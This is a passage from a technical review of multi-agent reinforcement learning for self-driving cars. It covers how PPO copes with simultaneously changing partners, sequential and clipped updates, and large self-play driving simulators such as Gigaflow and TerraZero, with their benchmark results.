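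Stored experience also becomes outdated. Algorithms such as QMIX and TD3 keep past driving in a replay buffer and reuse it many times. The records are accurate, but they can describe behaviour that other vehicles have since changed. If a partner used to yield half of the time and now yields 95 per cent of the time, a buffer with equal amounts of old and new experience makes going appear to be worth −2.03, although it is now worth 0.45.

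The critic has a similar problem. If each car goes half of the time, the average reward is −2, and a critic fitted to that traffic predicts −2. If the critic still predicts −2 once each car goes only 5 per cent of the time, the estimated advantage is 2.45 for going and 2.05 for yielding, so training reinforces whichever action the car took. As with the state-only critic, if the program uses full returns, this only adds noise, but if predictions stand in for later rewards, it biases the update. A large shift in the returns can also destabilise the critic's training. For this reason, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) rescales the critic's targets with a running average and standard deviation, which never hurt performance in the paper's tests and often improved it considerably.

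### One network, one simultaneous change

When all the cars share one network, each update changes every car's policy at once, so training cannot change one car while keeping the others fixed, as it could with separate networks. By the time a car has adapted to its partner, the same update has changed the partner in the same way.

But sharing also makes the change predictable. A program that trained car 1 separately would have to guess car 2's next policy, whereas with a shared network both cars' next policies are the same. Let the probability of going rise from 0.05 by δ in both cars. If each car treats the other as fixed, each expects the team to gain 0.4δ. The real change is

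$$0.4\,\delta+0.4\,\delta-12\,\delta^2.$$

The last term appears only because both cars changed, and it makes the total negative once δ exceeds 1/15. Before adopting the update, the program could calculate this or simulate a few thousand encounters with the new network in all the cars.

For a very small δ, the last term hardly matters. The shared gradient, which adds up the cars' separate gradients, therefore points in the right direction, and the danger lies in the length of the step. If the program follows this gradient with step size η, each update multiplies the distance between p, the shared probability of going, and its best value of 1/12 by 1 − 24η. With η = 0.01 the distance shrinks by about a quarter each time, but with η above 1/12 it grows. (That small steps converge fits the earlier results on potential games, of which a team is a special case.)

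If every pair among n cars interacted like this, the total expected gain would grow in proportion to n, while the sum of the pairwise terms would grow in proportion to n(n − 1)/2. If the expected gain per car stayed the same, the longest safe step would therefore shrink roughly as 1/n.

### How small changes add up

PPO does not calculate the pair terms. Its batch comes from the old traffic, so it evaluates each car's new policy against the other cars' old ones and relies on the clip to keep old and new close together. The clip acts on each car's ratio r separately, but the probability of a joint action changes by the product of the ratios,

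$$\frac{\pi^{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi^{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}r_i.$$

With the usual ε = 0.2, each ratio may lie between 0.8 and 1.2:

| Cars | Largest joint ratio | Smallest joint ratio | Increase per car that keeps the joint ratio at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.11 | 1.8% |
| 32 | 342 | 0.0008 | 0.57% |

The extremes occur only if all the ratios move in the same direction. A team reward encourages this because it credits every car's actions after a good outcome. On a long road, however, only the neighbours that can affect a car count towards its factor. With five such neighbours the factor is about 2.5, even if another 27 cars are learning further away.

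Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, analyse what this means for PPO. (A trust region is the range of policies close enough to the old one for the old data to remain a good guide.) They split the change in what one agent experiences into a part due to its own update and a part due to everyone else's. The second part violates the assumptions behind single-agent PPO, but a program that trains all the agents can keep it small by limiting all their updates. For N agents, their theorem states that agent k's return changes by at least

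$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}U_j-\frac{2N\gamma\,\xi\,\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $U_j$ is the gain from agent j's update, as estimated from the old data, ξ is the largest possible advantage, and α is the sum of how far each agent's action probabilities have moved. To keep α below a limit, each agent is allowed an equal share of that limit, so the clipping range should shrink as agents are added.

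This inequality is too weak to guarantee steady improvement, although Sun and colleagues present it as doing so. The predicted gains total at most 2ξα. With ten agents and γ = 0.99, the penalty subtracted from them is 1,980ξα, so the lower bound is never positive, however small the update. In the single-agent version, the penalty is proportional to α², so a small enough step can guarantee a gain. The multi-agent theorem does limit how much an update can harm an agent, and this limit tightens as the clipping range narrows.

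The experiments support the practical advice better than the theorem does. On four StarCraft battles, a clipping range of 0.1 gave steady improvement and the best results, while ranges of 0.5 and 1.0 soon stopped improving, especially with 10 or 27 agents. With the range fixed at 0.1, the total policy change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Sun and colleagues recommend ranges such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03 for the larger teams, but teams of five and eight learned too slowly at 0.01.

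They also tried clipping the product of all the ratios, which worked better than clipping each one, even with 27 agents. This limits the joint change directly, but it requires an advantage for the joint action. Also, once a record's product passes the limit in the favourable direction, that record stops contributing to every agent's update, even for agents that have hardly changed.

### Discarding or reweighting old experience

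The simplest way to deal with outdated experience is to discard it. PPO does this after each round, so it must keep simulating new driving. It still trains on each batch for several passes, called epochs, and with each pass the policies can move further from the ones that produced the data. Yu and colleagues note that single-agent PPO often runs for tens of epochs. In their multi-agent tests, 15 epochs consistently led to worse policies on the StarCraft maps they examined, while 5 or 10 worked well. They suspect that non-stationarity is the reason, since fewer epochs mean smaller policy changes, but they did not separate it from other possible causes, such as overfitting to the batch.

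Alternatively, a program can keep old records and correct them by weighting each one. The weight is the probability of the other cars' recorded actions under their new policies, divided by the probability of those actions under their old policies. All these probabilities are available in a simulator, but a car on the road would not know them for its neighbours.

Each weight is again a product of one factor per car, so the weights vary a lot. Suppose each of 32 other cars used to go half the time and now goes 60 per cent of the time. Each car contributes a factor of 1.2 if it went and 0.8 if it yielded. By the standard formula for effective sample size, 1,000 weighted records are equivalent to about 285 unweighted ones. With ten other cars, they are equivalent to about 676. Correction is useful when changes are small and neighbours are few, but it wastes most of the data when many cars have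 changed a little or a few have changed a lot.

### Updating the cars in turn

At the gap, changing one car at a time led from an average of 0.07 to the maximum of 1. Kuba and colleagues built their two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, on this idea. (HAPPO uses PPO's clip; HATRPO limits each update with an explicit constraint on how far the policy may move.)

Their own example has two agents that each choose a number, and the team reward is the product of the two numbers. The agents draw their numbers from bell curves centred on −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is −0.0625. The first agent can improve this by moving its centre up, and the second by moving its centre down. Each update can move a centre by at most 1. If only one agent moves, the average rises to 0.1875. If both move at once, their centres land at 0.75 and −0.75 and the average falls to −0.5625. If the second agent waits and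 responds to the first agent's new position, it moves up instead, to 1.25, and the average rises to 0.9375.

Kuba and colleagues write that the reward decreases in the joint direction, but that is true only for long steps. If both agents moved at once by less than 0.5 each, the average reward would still improve. The simultaneous update fails because it overshoots, as in the gap example.

The sequential method relies on a decomposition of the joint advantage:

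$$A(s,a)=\sum_{m=1}^{n}A_m(s,a_{1:m-1},a_m).$$

Each term measures what agent m's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it and averaging over the actions of those after it. At the gap, where each car goes 5 per cent of the time, car 1 adds 0.38 by going. Given that car 1 goes, car 2 adds 0.55 by yielding. The total, 0.93, is the difference between the reward of 1 and the previous average of 0.07. This sum holds in any cooperative game, unlike those used in value decomposition.

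In each round, the program updates the agents one at a time in a random order. It reweights the existing batch to account for the updates already made, so it needs no new driving between them. If car 1's probability of going has risen from 5 to 6 per cent, encounters in which it went count 1.2 times as much in car 2's update.

In theory, no round can lower the team's return, and the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. Both results assume exact advantages, but the practical algorithms use estimates. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later placed both algorithms in a more general family with the same properties.

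The reweighting becomes unreliable late in the sequence, where each weight is a product over all the agents already updated. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* constructs a game in which the average weight for the m-th agent is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$, which is 328 for the seventeenth. In the same study, the variance of the estimated advantages reached a million when HAPPO was trained on a simulated humanoid robot with 17 agents. Because the update order is random, the least reliable weights don't always go to the same agent. The study proposes clipping the weights, which beat the other methods in most of its tests. Another solution lets each agent see the actions of the agents before it, so no reweighting is necessary, but then the agents no longer act on their own observations alone.

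Sequential updates also conflict with a shared network, because when the program updates one car's policy, it updates every car's, leaving no other car to update in response. The method suits traffic with one network per type of vehicle, which the program could update in turn, although all vehicles of the same type would still change at once.

### Freezing the surrounding traffic

*MARL-PPS* (Cicek, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) keeps the other cars' policy fixed between updates while using only two networks. One car learns, and all the others drive with a frozen copy of its network. At long, fixed intervals, the program copies the learner's current network into the other cars and empties the replay buffer, so the buffer contains only experience with the policy those cars are currently using.

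The test used a simulated highway with two cars and an obstacle. The car behind the obstacle can change lane without slowing down only if the other car cooperates. Each car perceives 100 metres ahead and behind, and its reward includes a share of the rewards of cars within 25 metres. Over three runs of each method, periodic copying reached a higher reward than either separate networks that learn concurrently or a shared network copied at every step. The cars also kept up their speed, so they had not simply learned to avoid collisions by stopping.

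This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from a single scene with two cars, so it may not apply to dense traffic, and the comparison does not separate the effect of slower copying from the effect of emptying the buffer. The method also loses part of the benefit of sharing, because only one car's experience trains the network.

Freezing the traffic can make the problem at the gap worse. If the frozen car yields 95 per cent of the time, the learner has a whole period to learn to always go. The program then copies this policy into the other car, and they crash. In the next period the learner learns to always yield, and after the next copy neither car moves. Freezing has removed the drift within each period, but the jump between periods is as large as it can be. The highway scene avoids this because the obstacle is in only one car's lane, so the two cars observe different situations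 and one network can learn both roles.

A shorter period makes the jumps smaller but gives the learner less time with fixed traffic. Other recent methods vary the speed of learning. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions learning rules that work on several timescales and schemes for adapting quickly when a teammate's policy changes suddenly.

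### What a central critic can stabilise

A critic that receives every car's action removes one source of drift. At the gap, the value of both cars going is −10 however often it happens, so a critic for the joint action never has to relearn it. In a longer drive this helps only partly, because the value of a joint action also depends on how the cars behave afterwards, which still changes.

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the most common version of PPO with a central critic, gives the critic the state but not the actions. The critic's prediction for the gap is therefore an average over the cars' current behaviour, and has to change whenever that behaviour does. In *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026) point out that an action can receive quite different advantages from one update to the next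 because teammates are changing. PPO then uses these noisy advantages to adjust each agent's own action probabilities.

Car 1's best action can still change as car 2 learns, even if the critic gives the exact value of every joint action. Car 1 has to choose without knowing whether car 2 will yield, so its best action depends on car 2's current policy.

The critic's input also has to be manageable. Yu and colleagues found that concatenating all agents' observations worked badly, particularly in large teams. A compact description of the whole situation, combined with the agent's own observation, worked much better.

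### How plain PPO copes

Independent PPO can do well despite these difficulties, even though it has no special protection against them. It treats other agents as part of the environment, and its critic receives only the agent's own observations. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested it with agents that shared one policy network and one critic network. It clearly beat QMIX on three difficult maps.

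Without clipping, the method did poorly on all six maps in that comparison, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it. A lower learning rate slows every update, whereas clipping mainly stops further changes to action probabilities that have already moved a long way. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping prevents occasional catastrophic updates.

Yu and colleagues then tested PPO on four groups of cooperative tasks and found it about as good as or better than the established methods on most of them, with similar amounts of experience. These are median win rates from four StarCraft maps:

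| Map | Learning agents | Independent PPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 8 | 6 | 84.4% | 88.3% | 9.4% |
| Corridor | 6 | 98.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| 10 against 11 | 10 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| 27 against 30 | 27 | 69.5% | 93.8% | 39.1% |

The central critic made little difference on most maps but helped with 27 agents. It also helped more with more players in the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO averaged 23.89. With five players, independent PPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO averaged 23.04.

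Some of these differences reflect implementation more than principle. On the corridor map, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a win rate of 0 for an early version of MAPPO, but the version that Yu and colleagues tuned won every game in the median run. Yu and colleagues advise keeping the clipping range below 0.2, using few epochs and collecting large batches. The version of PPO that copes well with many learners is therefore one tuned to change its policy slowly.

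StarCraft is also a weak test of whether agents can respond to changing teammates. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the agent's index and the time step. These policies did as well as policies with full observations on several maps, and failed to learn anything useful on only four. Every battle on a map starts with the same units in the same positions, so a team can memorise a sequence of moves, and each agent can then predict its teammates' actions from the time step alone. A car can't rely on the time step at a junction, because different cars arrive at different times. Ellis and colleagues built a new version with random teams and starting positions, and leading algorithms struggled with many of its scenarios.

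Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that all their tasks had a common reward and a fixed list of actions, and that nearly all had identical agents. Cars, by contrast, steer continuously and often have their own rewards. However, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that PPO succeeds because one difficult simultaneous decision in a battle can become a series of easier ones. This may also apply to traffic, since two drivers approaching a gap have several seconds in which one can slow down and the other can respond.

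In COIN's tests where each vehicle learned from its own reward, TD3 did better than PPO in all three scenes, even though TD3 reuses stored experience and PPO discards it. Outdated experience evidently did not prevent TD3 from learning, but the algorithms differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much harm it did.

### A better barrier than the clip

Wijesundara and colleagues argue that PPO's clip has a flaw that matters more with many learners. Once a record's ratio r passes the limit, that record stops contributing to the update, so nothing pulls the ratio back if other records push it further. An earlier alternative, MASPO, replaces the clip with a penalty proportional to (r − 1)², which does pull the ratio back. But (r − 1)² rises only to 1 as r falls to zero, so a large negative advantage can still outweigh the penalty and drive an action's probability to zero.

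At the gap, a few crashes while the other car is still experimenting could give Go a very negative advantage, and its probability may collapse. When the other car later learns to yield reliably, the first car no longer tries Go often enough to learn that the other car now yields.

The new method, MARS, uses the penalty

$$r+\frac1r-2.$$

Doubling or halving a probability incurs a penalty of 0.5, and the penalty grows without limit as the ratio r approaches zero. Across 47 tasks in eight environments, with ten runs per method, MARS matched or beat MAPPO and MASPO in the overall result for each environment. Further tests linked the gains to the shape of the penalty and not just to looser limits. However, MARS does not directly limit joint change, because it penalises each agent's ratio separately. If ten cars each raise the probability of going by a fifth, the probability that all ten go rises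 about sixfold.

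## Self-play with one network driving all traffic

The largest driving experiments use PPO with its ordinary clip, and nothing in them limits how far the behaviour of all the cars changes together. They rely instead on a separate reward for each car, a very large amount of fresh experience, and differences between the cars. If one shared policy learns to drive well under these conditions, special methods for credit assignment and non-stationarity may be unnecessary.

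Most of the evidence comes from Gigaflow, a simulator and training program that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built at Apple and describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025).

### Gigaflow's world and its drivers

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors (GPUs), with up to 150 road users in each. The roads come from eight artificial CARLA maps, which the program stretches, shears and mirrors into 128 variants. Every road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination, often through intermediate waypoints. A full training run takes just under ten days and covers a trillion decisions and 1.6 billion kilometres. At the quoted rate of less than 5 dollars per million kilometres, the run costs less than 8,000 dollars.

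One network controls every agent, from pedestrians to lorries. It has three million parameters, as does a separate critic of almost the same design. The critic takes a single agent's observations as input, so the method is independent PPO with shared networks, as in the StarCraft experiments of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues.

Each agent observes its own motion, the nearby road layout and stop lines, and the position, size, direction and speed of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres. Other vehicles do not block its view. The hidden information is mostly about intentions, since an agent cannot observe the others' destinations or driving styles. It also cannot observe their acceleration, and the network has no memory. The agent therefore cannot tell a car that has just begun to brake from one holding the same speed until the braking car has slowed.

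Every 0.3 seconds, the agent chooses one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk. Its reward has nine terms, all about its own driving. Reaching a waypoint or the destination earns 1 point, and a collision at speed v (in metres per second) earns

$$-(\alpha+0.1\,|v|),$$

where the program draws α for each agent between 0 and 3. Other terms concern leaving the road, comfort, position in the lane, reversing and red lights, and most of their weights are random too. The network receives its own agent's weights, size and vehicle dynamics as conditioning.

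Cusumano-Towner and colleagues define this as a POSG. It is not a Dec-POMDP, because even two drivers with identical weights are rewarded for reaching different destinations. Gigaflow therefore avoids rather than solves the problem of dividing a team reward between cars. Its results do not show that the same method would work for a fleet whose operator wants to maximise total throughput.

### Why selfish drivers give way

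The reward has no term for helping other agents, yet the trained cars yield, merge and wait. The discount factor explains much of this. It is 0.999 per decision, so waiting ten seconds reduces the value of reaching a 1-point destination only to about 0.967. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second could instead go at once, with probability p of a crash that also prevents it from arriving. Going is then worth 1 − p(α + 2). The boldest driver, with α = 0, should go only if p is below about 1.6 per cent, and the most cautious only if p is below about 0.7 per cent. Orłowski's cars learned to give way for the same reason.

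The designers also adjusted the reward to make coordination easier. Drivers receive a small penalty at every time step except when they are standing still, which makes them more willing to wait. A bonus for moving forwards helps them avoid gridlock. The designers limited red lights to ten seconds during training so that cautious drivers would not become impatient and learn to run them. These choices achieve some of what other researchers seek through a cooperative reward or a better learning algorithm.

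Gigaflow also adds bad drivers. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. The program does not learn from these agents' experience, but the other agents have to cope with them. The aim is a defensive driver that stays safe when others don't cooperate and so depends less on any convention about who goes first.

### Keeping the eventful moments

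Self-play provides a curriculum without anyone designing it, because the surrounding traffic improves along with the learner. But as the cars drive better, they produce fewer dangerous encounters, and the data become mostly cars following a straight road. The critic predicts those stretches almost perfectly, so the advantages are close to zero and the policy learns very little from this data.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues respond with advantage filtering. After each round of driving, the program estimates the advantage of every recorded action and discards the record if

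$$|\hat A_t| < 0.01\,\bar A_{\max},$$

where $\bar A_{\max}$ is a running average of the largest absolute advantage in each round. If that average is 4, an action with an estimated advantage of 0.03 is dropped from the batch and one with an advantage of −0.5 stays. The filter removes about 80 per cent of all records, and more than 90 per cent early in training. The system then gets through 1.2 million decisions per second instead of 0.53 million.

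In a shorter training run, the policy trained without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one of the CARLA tests. In self-play, it also failed to reach its destination in time in up to 5 per cent of cases. The filter therefore improves the final policy as well as training speed, which surprised its designers.

It may help with non-stationarity too, although nobody has tested this. When other cars change their behaviour, the critic's predictions go wrong in exactly the encounters that the change affects. The advantages there grow, and those records survive the filter. (So do records whose advantages are large only because the critic is poor.)

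Filtering still leaves a very large number of records, since about 2.6 million agents act at once and each round lasts 128 decisions, which gives more than 300 million decisions before filtering. Averages over so much driving contain little random noise. But a larger batch does not fix the other problem from the narrow gap, where both cars make the same correct adjustment and together overshoot. To limit this overshoot, Gigaflow relies on PPO's clip at the usual 0.2 and on only three passes over each batch, close to what Yu and colleagues recommend.

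### Copies among copies

Two experiments measure directly how well the cars coordinate. In one, an obstruction closes all but one lane of a highway, and every car has to merge into the open lane. The same policy drives all of them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeated the test with policies from different stages of training:

| Decisions in training | What happened at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
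| 100 million | cars left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through |
| 5 billion | merging worked, but cars in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10 billion | cars from the left lane sometimes got through |
| 100 billion | every car got through reliably, with no incidents |

In a harder version, closed roads force three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights, and some cars have to turn left or make a U-turn. Learning this took the full trillion decisions. Both tests closely resemble the narrow gap, except that the cars' positions always differ and the encounter lasts long enough for a small difference to grow.

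The policy in the table would look like a failure of coordination after a billion decisions of training, and a researcher who stopped there might well blame credit assignment. Training on a hundred times more driving fixed the problem with the reward unchanged. Too little training may also explain some of the shortfalls in smaller studies that gave each agent its own reward.

In the second experiment, cars drove for a long time in traffic made up entirely of copies of the same network. On average, a car covered more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it collided or left the road. For comparison, the paper gives one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco.

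Conditions in the long drive were much easier than in training. The testers removed the noise in the vehicle dynamics, put 50 cars in each world, and gave all of them the same cautious weights. The cars made 15 decisions per second instead of about three, and perceived each other as slightly larger than they were. Real drivers have none of these advantages, so the comparison with human crash rates should be disregarded. The figure is still good evidence that copies of a cautious driver can share a road with each other.

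### One car among other traffic

Three established benchmarks then tested the policy as a single car. None of them had supplied any training data. The surrounding traffic follows rules, and the comparison is with the best system that existed for each benchmark at the time:

| Benchmark | Surrounding cars | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | rule-based, with staged events | 94.7 | 88.3 |
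| nuPlan val14, reactive | Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM along recorded paths | 99.16 | at most 94.3 |

(All scores are out of 100. The Waymax score is a formula that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised from progress, collisions and departures from the road.)

They also watched every collision in nuPlan and Waymax. In nuPlan there were 15 in 1,118 scenarios. Nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an invalid starting position, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two happened when another car ran a red light. In Waymax there were 187 in 44,097 scenarios. The scripted cars caused 55.6 per cent of these, for instance by swerving into the car under test. Another 41.7 per cent happened because the scenario began with road users already overlapping, typically a pedestrian and a vehicle. The policy could have avoided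 the remaining five, or 2.7 per cent.

In CARLA, gridlock among the benchmark's own cars caused 33 per cent of the recorded infractions. People darting into the road caused 20 per cent, and imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights another 16 per cent. The developers made these attributions themselves, but published videos of all the incidents. If the attributions are roughly right, the benchmarks can no longer distinguish a very good driver from a slightly better one.

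### TerraZero and the danger of symmetry

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), at the company Applied Intuition, reached a similar result with a different setup in *TerraZero*. They trained a policy of about 3.5 million parameters, again with PPO, individual rewards and no human demonstrations. The road layouts come from real maps, but the program places its own cars at random and uses no data on how people drove there.

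Wu and colleagues worry that a policy trained only against copies of itself may settle into what they call degenerate, perfectly symmetric equilibria. To prevent this, they randomise each car's reward weights, size, acceleration, steering and top speed, and they add road users that the network does not control. Some are cautious, normal or assertive IDM cars, and others use a stronger rule-based planner that compares several possible paths. There are also parked cars, crash sites, roadworks, and pedestrians who cross at crossings or in the middle of the road.

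Random weights alone do not settle who goes first, because each car knows only its own. At the narrow gap, let a car earn 1 for going alone and 0 for yielding, and let a collision subtract α + 1, as in Gigaflow at 10 metres per second. With α evenly spread between 0 and 3, the cars are in equilibrium if those with α below 1 go and the others yield. A third of the cars then go, so going is worth

$$\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}(\alpha+1)=\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\alpha),$$

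which is positive exactly when α is below 1. Both cars go in 11 per cent of encounters and neither goes in 44 per cent. If every car had the average α of 1.5 instead, each would go with probability 2/7, and both would go in 8 per cent. With random weights each car follows a definite rule, but from the other side of the gap that rule still looks like a coin toss.

The weights become useful when the encounter lasts longer. A bold driver approaches faster than a cautious one, and the other car can observe that speed.

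Scripted cars break the symmetry more directly, because they don't change when the network does. If a tenth of oncoming cars always go, a policy that always goes will keep crashing into them however the copies behave. Scripted cars also make a learning car's surroundings change more slowly, since part of the traffic stays fixed. The drawback is that the policy partly adapts to the particular way the scripted cars drive.

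On nuPlan's val14 test, TerraZero scores 94.19 and Gigaflow 93.8. This lead of about 0.4 points is too small to interpret, because scores reported under the same name can differ by far more. CaRL, another reinforcement learning planner, scores 90.60 in Wu and colleagues' table and 93.12 in another team's.

The result is more striking on InterPlan, which changes recorded nuPlan scenes into rare situations such as roadworks, accident sites, jaywalking pedestrians and overtaking against oncoming traffic. On the standard 80 scenarios, TerraZero scored 70.87 and the best earlier planner, which was rule-based, scored 63.66. On a larger set of 335, TerraZero scored 71.31 against 61.82. The policy rarely caused a collision, but its main weakness was that it often failed to get far enough.

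Wu and colleagues credit the generated road users, which is plausible because InterPlan's situations resemble the ones in training. But they did not train a policy without the scripted population, so this explanation is untested, and their results don't show whether symmetric outcomes would have appeared without it. Gigaflow had no scripted moving traffic, and the copies of its policy still learned to merge.

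Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the maps in one experiment, training shorter versions on different map sources and testing each on all the others. Average safety scores ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740, including the score of the policy trained on just five artificial CARLA towns. Real road geometry, one of the system's main attractions, therefore made little difference in this test. A policy that had seen only right-hand traffic also drove normally in Singapore, where people drive on the left, because it followed the direction of the lanes.

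TerraZero is a poor example of learning without special machinery. It rescales the critic's targets, as Yu and colleagues advise, and uses a correction called V-trace for actions whose probabilities have changed since the program recorded them. (V-trace corrects for changes in the car's own policy, not for those of its neighbours.) It also chooses which stretches of driving to learn from. A stretch i has a probability proportional to

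$$p_i\propto\Big(\sum_t|\hat A_{i,t}|\Big)^{0.85},$$

so one with ten times the total advantage is about seven times as likely to enter a batch. A second weight then reduces its influence on the update, which leaves it counting about 1.3 times as much early in training and almost the same as any other stretch at the end. Gigaflow's filter has no such correction.

TerraZero trains 8,192 agents at once on 16 GPUs, about 1/300 as many agents as Gigaflow. It reaches the same nuPlan score, so a policy can achieve that score without batches as large as Gigaflow's.

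### Training only one car

If self-play is the important part of training, a policy trained in traffic that doesn't learn should do worse. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, September 2026), from the car maker Xiaomi, makes this comparison. It presents a camera-based driving system whose teacher is a policy called DriveRL, which observes the positions of all nearby road users and keeps 0.8 seconds of their history. DriveRL normally controls one car per world. In half of the worlds the other road users follow their recordings, and in the rest the other cars follow the IDM.

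In the self-play version, the same network also drove up to ten other vehicles. The table shows the best of the four variants tried. The surrounding cars repeat their recorded paths in the replayed tests, and most of them follow the IDM in the reactive tests.

| nuPlan test | One learning car | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| val14, replayed | 95.16 | 95.09 |
| val14, reactive | 94.25 | 93.92 |
| Hard scenarios, replayed | 89.97 | 90.04 |
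| Hard scenarios, reactive | 89.18 | 88.96 |
| Random scenarios, replayed | 94.50 | 95.04 |
| Random scenarios, reactive | 95.00 | 95.63 |
| Average | 93.01 | 93.11 |

Self-play is ahead in three tests and behind in three. The other self-play variants averaged between 92.24 and 92.40, below the single car's average. DriveRL's score of 94.25 on val14 is also slightly above those of Gigaflow and TerraZero, so a policy can reach the top of this benchmark without training alongside another learner.

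The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The self-play version ran in a quarter as many worlds but for twice as many updates, so its main car collected about half as much experience. But choosing the best of four variants by their test scores favours self-play. Given both biases, a difference of 0.1 points doesn't show that either version is better.

More variety in training does not always improve results. The self-play average fell from 93.11 to 92.29 when training included noisy vehicle dynamics, gaps in the observed history and cars that brake suddenly. The cars may have become more robust in ways that nuPlan doesn't reward.

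*DriveZero* similarly argues that a policy gains nothing on nuPlan from learning to interact through self-play, because the scripted cars there don't respond as people do. The team chose self-play for the version they tested in a small fleet on real roads, including a crowded urban street. That choice shows what experienced engineers expect, but they published no figures comparing the two versions in real traffic.

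### Which ingredients matter

The three teams tested some of their ingredients by removing or replacing them. Others were simply present in a system that worked:

| Ingredient | Test |
|---|---|
| Discarding low-advantage records | Gigaflow with and without the filter |
| Random dynamics and random reward weights | Gigaflow without each of them |
| Source of the maps | TerraZero, in shorter runs |
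| Surrounding cars that also learn | DriveZero, with unequal amounts of training |
| Own rewards instead of a team reward | none |
| Very large batches | none |
| One shared network instead of several | none |
| Scripted road users | none |

Three of the untested ingredients are central to the claim: a separate reward for each car, large batches and one shared network. Separate rewards very probably matter, because a reward averaged over all cars performed badly in the experiments of Peng and colleagues. The evidence for large batches and a shared network is only that systems with these features succeed. Runs of Gigaflow with smaller batches, or with several networks, would be needed to show whether the features cause the success. OpenGigaflow, an open reproduction announced by December 2026, could make such runs possible outside Apple.

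Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured how random weights and dynamics affect the error rate on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. These tests put one car in scripted traffic, so the effects may differ for cars that have to coordinate with each other.

### What a score in scripted traffic measures

A car among drivers with fixed habits faces an ordinary POMDP, however many drivers there are. Its score measures how well it has adapted to those habits. If the scripted cars at the narrow gap always go, a policy that always yields gets a perfect score, but two copies of it would wait for each other forever. If the scripted cars always brake, the best policy is to always go, which also scores perfectly, but two copies of it would crash.

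nuPlan itself contains signs of this. When a car repeats the path of the recorded human driver and everyone else follows the recording too, it scores 93.53 on val14. When most of the others follow the IDM instead, the same path scores 80.32. The driving is identical, but it no longer fits the traffic around it.

Traffic lights are another example. They tell drivers which of them should go, but nuPlan's score doesn't measure whether a car obeys them. In an experiment with a smaller training set-up, *DriveZero* added a penalty for running red lights. Violations fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but the policy scored lower in all six tests than the one trained without the penalty.

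A better measure comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark in which the policy controls nearly all the traffic. It gives a system 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and lets it drive up to 128 road users for the next 8 seconds. The benchmark is designed to measure realism, but it also shows how often vehicles collide. With TerraZero in control, 0.6 per cent of vehicles collided, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 per cent for three other self-play methods and 6 per cent for the better of two systems that imitate human driving.

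In an earlier edition of this challenge, 0.51 per cent of the vehicles that had not collided in reality, excluding the recording car, collided under Gigaflow's control. The figure was 0.12 per cent when every road user stood still, because some recordings begin with overlapping outlines. The difference amounts to very roughly one collision per half hour of driving. Much of this may come from errors in the recorded positions, noise that the testers added to match the recordings, and the simple rule that moved the pedestrians. Still, the 17.5-year accident-free record comes from Gigaflow's own, tidier simulation, and copies of the same network did not reproduce it in scenes taken from real streets.

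In all these joint tests, the cars share one set of parameters. Killing and colleagues tested coordination more strictly by pairing policies from separate training runs in their narrow lane. No equivalent test has been published for any of the three large systems, so it is unknown whether two separately trained Gigaflow policies would coordinate on which car merges first.

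## Shared policies among human drivers and unfamiliar partners

Two policies that each drive well among copies of themselves can still crash when they meet. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained ten agents to travel between goals on a grid, with 1 point for each goal and −5 for hitting another agent. In 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent that earned a high reward among partners that kept to its own side earned less among nine agents from a run that had settled on the other side.

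Driving on the left and driving on the right are conventions, rules that work equally well provided everyone follows the same one. Self-play settles on one through chance events early in training, and nothing in training favours the one people use, because no people are present. Mixed traffic thus violates the Dec-POMDP's assumption that someone chooses all the policies together.

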